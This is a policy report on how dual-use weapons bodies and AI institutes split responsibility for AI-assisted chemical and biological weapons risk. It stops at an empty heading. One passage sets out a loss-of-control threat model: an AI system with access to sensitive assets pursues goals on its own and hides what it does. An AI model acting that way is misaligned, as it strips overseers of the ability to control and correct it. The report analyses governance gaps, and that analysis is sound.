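# How AI institutions and dual-use control bodies can share responsibility for the risks of advanced AI

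## Two sets of institutions and what each may do

A dual-use technology is one that people can use for both peaceful and harmful purposes. Examples include many industrial chemicals, pathogens, nuclear materials and computer chips, as well as the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. A model that helps a chemist plan how to make a medicine may also help someone plan how to make a poison. Governments have controlled some dual-use technologies for decades through treaties, inspectorates and export licences. In this report, "dual-use bodies" are the institutions that do this work, and "AI bodies" are public institutions that test, study or regulate advanced AI. AI bodies are much newer, and the first national institute of this kind dates from 2023. The two groups have separate laws, budgets and staff, but dangers that involve both AI and weapons concern them both.

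A company testing a new model before release might find that it gives more help towards making a chemical weapon than a library or search engine does. While the model is still on the company's own servers, a government's AI institute can test it if the company agrees. The institute's staff know how to draw out and score a model's abilities, but judging whether its advice would work in a laboratory takes weapons chemists, who mostly work for defence ministries and the international chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague. The inspectorate can send people into a chemical plant but has no comparable routine right to examine a model. Neither institution can forbid the release, so the company decides unless national or European law provides otherwise.

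### The dual-use bodies

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate in The Hague, carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which bans chemical weapons and requires monitoring of the chemicals that could be used to make them. The UN Evaluation Group (UNEG) lists the OPCW as having 193 member states and about 500 staff. In the OPCW's budget decision (2025), the member states appropriated €82.9 million for 2026, about 40 per cent of it for verification, and approved 210 Article VI inspections for that year and 241 for 2027. Article VI covers peaceful uses of chemistry, so these inspections take place at ordinary factories, many of them private. The member states also called on 32 of their number to pay overdue contributions.

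The Chemical Weapons Convention dates from a time when the main worry was armies. Its members have since applied it to terrorism without writing a new treaty. In a decision of December 2001, the Executive Council of the OPCW treated full implementation of the Convention as itself a contribution to counter-terrorism, and an annual note by the OPCW (2026) still follows that decision. Under this approach, the organisation guards against chemical attacks by individuals mostly by making sure that governments control their own chemicals and factories and have adequate criminal laws.

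Nothing similar exists for biology. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, has an Implementation Support Unit of four people in Geneva, inside the UN's disarmament office. Its staff prepare meetings, collect the reports that member states file about their own laboratories, and match states that need help with states that offer it. They cannot inspect anything, and the members have talked for years about whether to strengthen the treaty.

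The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna is the largest of the dual-use bodies, with about 2,500 staff. It promotes peaceful nuclear technology and signs "safeguards" agreements with individual states, under which it checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors count and measure a material that is physical and scarce, which is one reason the popular comparison with AI needs care. The agency would have no role in the chemical case.

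UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges every state, whatever treaties it has joined, to forbid non-state actors to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control related materials that could be used for them. The 1540 Committee, made up of the Council's 15 members, reviews compliance with help from a small group of experts. It has no inspectors and visits a country only when that country invites it. The resolution's definition of "related materials" includes technology on national control lists. A state that put an AI model or its weights on such a list could argue that the resolution covers them, but the argument would be much weaker without the listing.

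Four informal groups of exporting countries try to keep their members' lists of sensitive goods consistent. The Australia Group covers chemical and biological items, the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear items, the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and drones, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and general dual-use goods, including electronics and software. None is based on a treaty. Members agree on a list by consensus and write it into their own law, and a national office then grants or refuses licences. In the United States that office is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce. BIS can fine a company, which no international body in this field can do.

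### The AI bodies

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both institutes test models mainly by agreement with the developers, and both belong to an international network that formerly had another name. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, which has some of the leading developers, is not a member.

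The network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when its members adopted the new name at a meeting in San Diego. Britain also became its coordinator there, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name describes the network's work better. In July 2026 in Seoul, the network presented its first guidance document, which covers how an evaluator should define the aim of a test, keep results comparable, bring out a model's full ability and keep records. The guidance helps anyone who has to judge a claim that a model can help with a weapon, but it gives the network no say over what happens next. The members also still have separate interests. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, wrote that the centre would use the network's discussions to advocate for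 American interests as well as for sound measurement.

The European Union went further than its partners with its AI Act of 2024, which places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models on the EU market. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises compliance and can demand documents, evaluate models and prepare fines.

The United Nations divides its work on AI into a civilian track and a military one. The civilian track began in August 2025, when the General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a scientific panel and an annual conference of governments and others, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Assembly confined both bodies to "the non-military domain". It asked the panel for one summary report a year, "policy-relevant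 but non-prescriptive", and told the Secretary-General to staff both bodies from existing resources and voluntary contributions. States may decide whether to continue the arrangement at the Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

The panel published its first output, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), on 1 July 2026; a full report is due in 2027. Security is part of one of its seven subject areas. In the United Nations' (2026) announcement, panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, warned that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophe, whether on its own or in the hands of malicious users. So the panel evidently considers deliberate harm to be within its "non-military" scope, and it could study the chemical case in general terms. Its task under the resolution is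 to synthesise existing research, and it has no mandate to examine one company's model.

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, reports in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* that more than 3,000 people attended, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The recurring themes were the gap between rich and poor countries in AI, technical capacity, human rights and the protection of children. The General Assembly had listed seven subjects for the Dialogue. The first is "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and none mentions weapons. The second session is due in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs are to consult governments on common understandings about priorities for AI governance, and a government that wanted weapons risks on the agenda could raise them in those consultations.

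The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), a research body in Geneva with its own statute, handles military AI. It opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in June 2026. On 20 October its director, Robin Geiss, announced that the centre would launch a forum two days later for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026) lists three areas of work: voluntary guidelines for companies that design military AI, a shared lexicon for terms such as "autonomy" and "safety", and the misuse of AI by non-state armed groups. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes Geiss as "vague on exactly what the initiative will do". Geiss did say that the centre had received money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain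 and France, and few AI projects could attract all five as funders.

UNIDIR includes weapons of mass destruction and counter-proliferation in its description of the centre's field. This scope and the work on armed groups bring the centre closer to the chemical case than any other UN body for AI, but it remains a place for research and discussion. In UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026), Geiss said that the trouble with AI governance was parallel efforts that do not connect, and that the goal was better coordination, not a single framework.

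The table sets the bodies side by side. Where a budget or staff figure belongs to a particular year, the year stands beside it.

| Body | Legal basis | What it controls or covers | Whom it can compel | Can it inspect? | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW | Chemical Weapons Convention, in force 1997 | Chemical weapons; toxic chemicals and their precursors | Member states | Yes: declared plants, and other sites if a member state alleges a breach | 500 staff; €82.9 million (2026) |
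| BWC Implementation Support Unit | Decision of the BWC's member states, 2006 | Meetings, reports and offers of help under the treaty | Nobody | No | Four staff |
| IAEA | Statute of 1957; safeguards agreements with states | Nuclear material in peaceful use | States with safeguards agreements | Yes, within the terms of each agreement | 2,500 staff; regular budget above €400 million |
| 1540 Committee | Security Council Resolution 1540, 2004 | States' measures to keep weapons from non-state actors | Nobody itself; the resolution binds all states | No; visits by invitation | 15 Council members and up to nine experts |
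| Export-control groups | Political understandings among governments | Common lists of sensitive goods and technology | Nobody; members apply the lists in national law | No | Wassenaar has a small secretariat; the others rely on member governments |
| BIS (United States) | Export Control Reform Act, 2018 | Exports of dual-use goods, software and technology | Companies and persons under US export law | Yes, including visits to buyers abroad with the host state's consent | $191 million (fiscal 2024) |
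| AISI (United Kingdom) | Government decision, 2023 | Testing of advanced models | Nobody; developers give access by agreement | Tests models that developers share | £100 million in initial funding (2023) |
| CAISI (United States) | Unit of NIST, 2023 | Testing and measurement methods | Nobody; developers give access by agreement | Tests models that developers share | Up to $10 million (fiscal 2024) |
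| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Agreement among its members, 2024 | Shared guidance on testing | Nobody | No | Ten members |
| EU AI Office | EU AI Act and Commission decision, 2024 | General-purpose models on the EU market | Model providers, through the Commission | Yes: documents and models | More than 125 staff (2025) |
| UN scientific panel on AI | General Assembly Resolution 79/325, 2025 | Assessments of non-military AI | Nobody | No | 40 members; existing UN resources |
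| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | The same resolution | Discussion of non-military AI | Nobody | No | Up to two days a year |
| UNIDIR's centre on AI | UNIDIR programme, 2026 | Research and dialogue on AI and security | Nobody | No | Funders include the five major nuclear powers |

### Advising, setting rules and enforcing them

Most entries in one column are "nobody" because institutions with similar names do different jobs. Advisory institutions, such as the UN panel, the network of AI institutes and UNIDIR, produce findings or guidance that their audience may ignore without breaking any law. Rule-setting institutions decide what others must or must not do, as the Security Council did in Resolution 1540 and the European Parliament and the EU's member governments did in the AI Act. Enforcing institutions find out whether somebody has broken a rule and can impose a consequence, such as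 a fine, a refused licence or an order to withdraw a product.

The export-control groups do not fit neatly into this scheme. Their members agree on detailed lists, but the groups cannot legally oblige even those members to adopt them. The lists become legally binding only when a national legislature or ministry turns them into regulations, after which an exporter in that country can go to prison for ignoring them.

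The OPCW and the IAEA are strong at verifying facts but weak at punishing violations, which matters for any plan to copy them. If the IAEA's board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it reports the state to the UN Security Council, whose members decide whether to impose sanctions. The OPCW's members can suspend a state's rights within the organisation, as they did with Syria's in 2021, but they too must turn to the UN for anything harsher. Proposals for "an IAEA for AI" often seem to describe an agency that could shut a project down, but the IAEA has no power to shut down a reactor.

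Testing by an AI institute is also fact-finding, and it is only advice unless a law ties a decision to the result. France's institute has published advice for evaluators with little time or money. According to AISI's summary, they should first settle which decision a test will inform, for whom, and what result would change the next step. In the chemical case, the decision belongs to the company, which already has its own result. An official test would add an independent opinion, which may matter a great deal to a careful developer but very little to a reckless one.

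Of the bodies in the table, only BIS and the EU AI Office can act against a company directly. BIS has power over exports, and the EU AI Office has power over models on the European market. A US company that sold access to the model only to American customers would largely fall outside the authority of both.

### How a treaty reaches a company

A treaty creates duties for the states that consent to it. A company is not a party to it and in most cases cannot legally breach it. In some countries a ratified treaty becomes part of domestic law at once, but even there a court will rarely send anyone to prison unless a statute defines the crime and the penalty. Treaties against weapons therefore oblige governments to legislate. Article VII of the CWC, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *National Implementation Measures*, requires each state to forbid people and companies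 ("natural and legal persons") to do anything that the Convention forbids to states. The state must back this ban with criminal law and apply it to everyone on its territory and to its own citizens abroad.

Each state must also name a National Authority, an office that deals with the OPCW on its behalf. National law requires the owner of a private factory to report certain chemicals to this office, and the OPCW's checklist for legislators treats mandatory reporting by people and companies as an essential part of the law. The National Authority combines the reports into a declaration to the OPCW. The OPCW chooses a site from the declarations and notifies the government, which brings the inspectors there. National law requires the owner to let them in. In the United States, if the owner refuses, officials can ask a judge for a warrant.

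National governments handle every link except choosing the site and inspecting it, and the links vary in strength. The OPCW lets each state decide the size and structure of its National Authority. In a country with little chemical industry, it may be one or two people inside a ministry, while a country with a large industry may need a separate agency. This flexibility makes sense for factories, which stay in one place, but it suits AI models less well because people in countries with no AI industry can use a model over the internet.

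National courts can further limit how a treaty is applied. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a woman who had spread toxic chemicals on a former friend's car and door. She had been convicted under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Convention's definition of a chemical weapon is broad enough to cover her act, but the justices concluded that Congress had not clearly meant the statute to reach an ordinary local assault.

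European Union law is the main exception to this indirect route. EU regulations such as the AI Act bind companies directly, because the member states gave the Union that power in its founding treaties. No organisation that deals with weapons has received a similar power.

The CWC's reporting requirements do not apply to the company with the unreleased model, because a model is not a chemical and no declaration form covers one. The Convention also prohibits assisting anyone "in any way" to do what it forbids, and the American statute extends this prohibition to individuals and companies. But the statute punishes only those who act knowingly, so a company that released the model hoping nobody would misuse it would probably not be committing an offence, however well it understood the danger. A legislature would have to create any duty to test the model before release or to withhold it after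 a bad result.

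## When a risk falls between jurisdictions

In most countries, the company with the unreleased model can release it without breaking any law, and no public institution has to decide whether it should. This is a jurisdictional gap, which exists when no institution has the duty, the power and the means to act on a risk. A duty is a task that a law, treaty or government decision assigns to an institution, which can then be held to account if it does nothing. Power is the legal authority to investigate and intervene, for example by demanding documents or refusing a licence. Means are the staff, money, knowledge and access that the work requires.

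If any one of these is missing, no institution is really responsible for the risk. Britain's AISI has the task of testing advanced models and the skill to do it, but it cannot make a developer change anything. The UN Security Council could in theory order every state to control a dangerous model, but no rule obliges it to consider AI models. A National Authority in a small country may have a legal duty to control toxic chemicals and the right to enter factories, but with two officials and no chemist it can inspect only a few. In all three cases, an official could truthfully say that the risk was someone else's responsibility or that nothing more was possible.

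Institutions can meet the three conditions jointly. For example, AISI and an export-control office might meet them if a law obliged the office to act on AISI's test results. But institutions that have no duty to respond to one another do not meet the conditions just because their combined powers would cover them. AISI may be able to draw out a model's abilities, defence chemists to judge them and BIS to stop an export, but the model may still go on sale if none of them has to act on the others' findings.

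### Gaps, overlaps and rules that nobody applies

People often use "gap" for any failure of control. The table separates four situations, because they call for different remedies.

| Situation | What goes wrong | Example | What could put it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | No institution has the duty, the power and the means | Nobody has to rule on the release of a model that could help a poisoner | A new law, a wider mandate or a binding link between institutions |
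| Overlap | Two institutions have authority over the same task, and may contradict each other or each leave it to the other | Toxins, which fall under both the BWC and the CWC | An agreement on which institution leads |
| Unfunded mandate | An institution has the duty and the power but not the money or staff | A National Authority with two officials and a large chemical industry | A budget |
| Unenforced rule | An act is illegal, but nobody detects or punishes it | A state that secretly breaks the BWC | Inspections, or the will to use existing powers |

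An unfunded mandate is technically also a gap, since the means are missing. It deserves its own name because the law already assigns the work, and a finance ministry can solve the problem without a new treaty. The distinction is less clear in practice, since a legislature that dislikes a task may assign it to an office and then decline to fund it.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how an unenforced rule differs from a missing one. It clearly bans biological weapons but provides no inspections. According to the Georgetown Security Studies Review, states rely instead on voluntary yearly exchanges of information, consultations between member states, complaints to the Security Council and, if somebody alleges an attack, an investigation arranged by the UN Secretary-General. A state that cheats may well escape notice, but another ban would not help to catch it. By contrast, no rule covers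 the unreleased model, so even excellent inspectors would have nothing to enforce.

Two institutions can also both have some claim to a risk without either having to act on it. CFG's *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 brief from a European think tank, points out that the OPCW must work against chemical weapons whether or not AI helped to make them. But the brief found it unclear whether the OPCW or an AI regulator would act first, and how, if the OPCW learned of an AI model with dangerous chemical abilities. Neither would be required to act, and the OPCW has no power over AI companies.

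### A ban that depends on purpose

Weapons treaties written decades ago cover even something a computer designed last week, because of how their drafters defined a weapon.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, so states could still develop and store them. NTI, an American non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, writes in *The INTENT Framework* (2025) that attitudes to biological weapons changed after British and American programmes discovered how important airborne spread was. The Biological Weapons Convention's definition of these weapons dates from 1972, after the Cold War powers had spent years testing them.

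Article I of that Convention, which UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* reproduces, bans biological agents, and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", in types and quantities that have no justification for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes. Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention works similarly. It defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on living processes. Such a chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, research or medicine, and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this approach the general purpose criterion.

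Waterworks, for example, use chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but the German army used it to kill soldiers in 1915. Under the criterion, the tank at the waterworks is lawful, while the same chlorine in a shell is a chemical weapon. Officials cannot observe purpose directly, so they treat the type and quantity of a chemical as evidence of it. A hospital laboratory might have a reason to keep a few milligrams of a toxin, but it would have difficulty justifying a barrel.

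The Chemical Weapons Convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which mainly determine what factories must report and which sites inspectors routinely visit. Readers often mistake these lists for the ban itself. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use that states developed or used primarily as weapons, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a student guide from a federation of UN associations. Chlorine is on none of the three schedules. The Biological Weapons Convention has no list, and its members have reaffirmed at successive review conferences that the criterion covers all future scientific developments relevant to the treaty (Wikipedia, 2019).

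### From the weapon to the tool

Suppose a chemist uses AI to design a poison and then makes it to kill people. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies in full, because its definition of a chemical weapon does not depend on how the chemical was designed. A state that did this would violate the treaty, and a private person would be committing a crime in any country that had passed the laws the treaty requires.

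The model that helped with the design is neither a toxic chemical nor a biological agent. Both treaties also ban certain equipment, but only munitions, means of delivery and similar devices for hostile use. A government that trained a model specially for a secret weapons programme would probably be breaking the ban on developing weapons. By contrast, a company that sells a general assistant to millions of people has no hostile purpose and does not know which customer, if any, has one.

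In Modern Diplomacy's *Governing the Unseen*, security researcher Rimsha Malik writes that the biological treaty "forbids results and not facilitators". This is about right for a developer that neither wants nor knows of any particular misuse, but slightly too strong in general, since both weapons treaties also ban assistance.

Governments would struggle to apply the purpose test to AI models because it depends on physical evidence that software does not provide. The same copy of a model can serve both a hospital and a poisoner, and the number of copies does not indicate what users intend. Even a full record of a conversation may not reveal the user's purpose, because legitimate research can resemble dangerous work. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed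 from toxic components of snake venom. The company warns that sophisticated actors exploit this ambiguity by making dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. In most cases only the developer can see the conversations, so a private institution is best placed to judge their purpose.

The treaties therefore cover the weapon but not the tool or its developer. Some officials at the dual-use bodies recognise that AI requires changes. Modern Diplomacy's *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI* reports that Fernando Arias, then Director-General of the OPCW, told a conference in Berlin in June 2024 that implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention "must be adapted" to developments including AI. Arias was speaking of how states carry out the treaty, which leaves open whether they could regulate developers without new law.

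### Four cases

Ricin, a poison found in castor beans, falls under the Biological Weapons Convention as a toxin and under the Chemical Weapons Convention as a toxic chemical, listed on Schedule 1. Both treaties cover toxins because they come from living things but are not alive and cannot spread from person to person. Chemists can also make some toxins artificially, which, according to a United Nations legal guide, brings synthetic toxins closer to chemical weapons. For ricin, this overlap is fairly benign, because the OPCW has inspectors, although the biological treaty's four-person unit does not. Most other toxins are on no schedule. Both treaties ban them as weapons, but nobody routinely checks on them, so they pose an enforcement problem.

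The Chemical Weapons Convention covers a newly designed toxic chemical from the moment somebody makes it for a hostile purpose, even if the chemical is on none of the Convention's lists. The nerve agent that attackers used in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was unlawful even though it was not listed at the time. But the lists affect the chance of discovery. A laboratory that makes a few grams of an unlisted substance normally has nothing to declare, so it gets no routine inspection. Governments have a duty to outlaw such weapons and police have the power to investigate, but their means are weak because nobody knows where to look. If an AI model proposed the substance, the developer may hold the earliest evidence that it exists, but the Convention does not require the developer to report it.

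Some laboratories now use robots to run experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. A customer who ordered part of a weapon would commit a crime in any country with adequate laws, and the laboratory's host state would have to act if it found out. But neither treaty specifically requires the laboratory to check its customers or to examine the combined purpose of their orders. The customer might live in one country, use an AI model from a second and hire a laboratory in a third, splitting the work so that each order looked harmless. Resolution 1540 obliges all three governments to keep weapons out of private hands, but lets them decide whether that means screening laboratory customers. A country that has not decided has a real gap, though an ordinary national law could close much of it.

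The fourth case is an AI system that escapes its operators' control. No weapons treaty addresses this risk. It may involve no chemical or pathogen, and possibly no person with a hostile purpose, so the general purpose criterion may have nothing to apply to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model's safety report, describes one version of the risk. An AI system that people rely on heavily has access to sensitive assets, pursues goals by itself and can hide what it is doing. It then takes actions that permanently raise the odds of a later catastrophe. Anthropic rated this risk very low in February 2026 and low in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised the rating to reflect uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

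The AI bodies have no obvious partner for handling the risk of losing control of an AI system. The EU AI Office and institutes such as AISI can examine the risk, but there is no inspectorate with decades of experience for them to work with, as there is for chemistry in the OPCW. If an uncontrolled system tried to obtain a pathogen, the biological institutions would have something to investigate, but the most important event, the loss of control, would already have happened. Better cooperation with dual-use bodies can therefore do little about this risk, and somebody has to assign responsibility for it separately, perhaps through a default rule for who acts when a risk fits no mandate.

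### Is existing law enough?

Some would reply that governments already have the laws they need. CFG notes that at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers connected the weapons-related abilities of AI with the two conventions and Resolution 1540. A sceptic could also argue that the general purpose criterion covers every future poison, that murder is a crime everywhere, and that no government licenses chemistry textbooks because a reader might misuse one. On this view, rules for AI models would burden honest researchers and add little, because the hard part of making a weapon is the laboratory work.

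This account is right about who is guilty after an attack, but it is less convincing about prevention. Criminal law usually applies only once somebody plans or starts to make a weapon, whereas the most useful decision about a model may come months earlier, before its release. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), no court can get back the copies people have downloaded. Modern Diplomacy gives an example from biology. When AI systems learned to predict the structure of proteins, researchers shared the tools around the world, and no UN mechanism required a joint assessment of whether they changed the biological threat. No institution was responsible for making such an assessment, though it might have found nothing to worry about.

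How much this gap matters depends on how much the models help. If they add almost nothing to what a search engine provides, the gap is real but may not be worth closing. *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, from the Future of Life Institute, an American advocacy group, argued that language models reduce the biological skill an attacker needs. Until recently, evidence for such claims came mostly from written tests and planning exercises, with very few people doing laboratory work.

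*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, the researchers brought 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to a site in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together imitate the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was a harmless stand-in. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the staff who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

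The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant, and its direction was the opposite of what most people had feared. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The secondary results are less reassuring. AI users had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of them succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of those without AI. They also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI reduced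 the chance of success.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but poor evidence that they gave no help. The team had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Participants also had a working laboratory and materials, so the trial did not test whether AI helps people obtain either.

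Most importantly, developers have since replaced those models several times. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk" or applying it to models connected to tools that automate laboratory work. The remotely operated laboratory is such a tool, and it could remove some of the manual steps where the novices failed.

### What Anthropic concluded in 2026

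For newer models, much of the public evidence comes from the companies that make them. Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and a model that reaches one is supposed to receive matching safeguards. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a known weapon with catastrophic potential. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons, and a model reaches it if it could replace the rare experts whom even a well-funded team would otherwise need.

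Throughout 2026 Anthropic treated its strongest models as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. When it released Claude Mythos 5 in June, it called the decision on the higher threshold "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also wrote that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same conclusions about both thresholds for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports the same conclusions for that model three weeks later. In November Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold either.

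The report on Mythos 5.1 shows the evidence behind such a verdict. On a test of practical virology questions with images, the model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. It also exceeded Anthropic's threshold for concern on two long virology tasks. Specialists in biology and chemical defence then tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with its help and rated its contribution from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2, which indicates that it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4, the score for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic concluded that the model had few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and often made mistakes that only experts would notice.

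Anthropic treats its models as having reached the lower threshold as a precaution, because it finds the question hard to settle with confidence. Its verdict therefore need not contradict the trial, although both concern people with modest training. The trial cannot settle the question either, because it used different models and its novices attempted only part of the work. Anthropic's tests do cover current models and experienced users, but they mostly score answers and plans. Hong and colleagues found that strong results on written tests may overstate how much a model helps in the lab.

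The trial and the thresholds also do not show how many people want to cause harm. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that the company blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support weapons development. This weakens the argument that only novices would try to cause harm, but it does not establish that the scientists intended to make a weapon or that the models gave them anything they lacked.

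A company's verdict also depends on the threshold it sets. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) included a revised threshold for new weapons. The Next Web reports that the earlier wording covered models that could "significantly help" an attacker, while the new wording requires a model to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might significantly help such attackers but judged that they did not meet the new test. There may be good technical reasons for the change, since "significantly help" is vague. But Anthropic rewrote a standard that it had to meet itself, and no public institution had to approve the new version.

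Anthropic's safeguards raise a similar problem. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic's later review found no clearly concerning misuse, and the company, to its credit, disclosed the lapse itself. But during those eleven months, there was no outside inspector who might have caught the failure.

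Safeguards can also change after a model's release. The non-profit SecureBio now repeatedly tests models from ten developers on the same 542 biology questions (*Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, 2026). In early November one Anthropic model went from answering about 37 per cent of the harmless questions to about 57 per cent. The change may well have helped researchers, but a report published at launch could not have recorded it.

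Outside reviewers have examined how Anthropic reaches its higher-threshold verdicts. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed that the November model fell short but asked what result would have led Anthropic to decide otherwise. He expects models to overcome their present weaknesses eventually and is not convinced that these tests would reveal it in advance. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an independent assessment of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, pointed out that the verdict depends on evaluations that take a great deal of human work. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help govern the company, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but had not done so when the August report appeared.

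## A new agency, wider mandates or links between existing bodies

Anthropic could rewrite its own threshold for new weapons because no public institution had a duty to approve the change. Governments could create such a duty by founding an international agency for AI, giving existing dual-use bodies authority over AI models, or keeping all mandates as they are but requiring institutions to respond to one another's findings.

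| Design | What governments would have to agree | Who could block it | Gap it would close |
|---|---|---|---|
| New international agency | A treaty on what members declare, who inspects and who rules on violations | Any country with leading developers, by staying out | Missing power over developers, including where an AI system escapes control |
| Wider mandates for dual-use bodies | A treaty amendment or a joint decision by members, and the money to act on it | A single member, wherever the rules require consensus | Missing duty in a field where the body already has the experts, chiefly chemistry |
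| Formal links | An agreement between institutions, or a national law that makes one answer the other | Ministries, security services that guard secrets, and developers that withhold access | Knowledge and power that exist in separate institutions |

Governments can choose more than one of these options. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that they would have to both strengthen existing frameworks and create new ones to address the risks of new biotechnology.

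### What an "IAEA for AI" would copy

Of the three ideas, a new agency is the most popular with public figures. In September 2026 a candidate for UN Secretary-General called for AI regulation like that for nuclear weapons (AFP, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). A day later, in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, appealed to the world's experience with nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. In *Global AI governance*, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) count UN Secretary-General António Guterres, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and OpenAI's Sam Altman among those who had already asked for a body modelled on existing ones such as the IAEA.

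*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Supporters of the IAEA model want an agency that sets standards, does technical research, promotes safe uses and checks that members keep their promises. Checking is the hardest of these jobs. Under a nuclear safeguards agreement, a state declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare the results with the state's accounts. If plutonium is missing, they can report a discrepancy to the agency's board without having to guess anyone's intent.

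An AI agency might ask its members to declare large data centres and training runs, and then inspect what they declare. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) mentions another option, in which the agency could certify national regulators and leave the inspections to them. Either way, the company with the chemistry-capable model would have to show it to the agency or a national regulator before release.

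Some proposals go much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the full text of a treaty and a plan to introduce it in stages. The treaty would hold back AI far more capable than humans until developers could build it safely, at an acknowledged cost to industry and financial markets. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk that draws on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an international body that would ban large training runs and restrict research. The speaker considers sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure as penalties, but concedes that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

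An agency with authority over AI models could deal with any danger they pose. That includes an AI system escaping its operators' control, which no dual-use body is equipped to handle.

### Where the comparison breaks down

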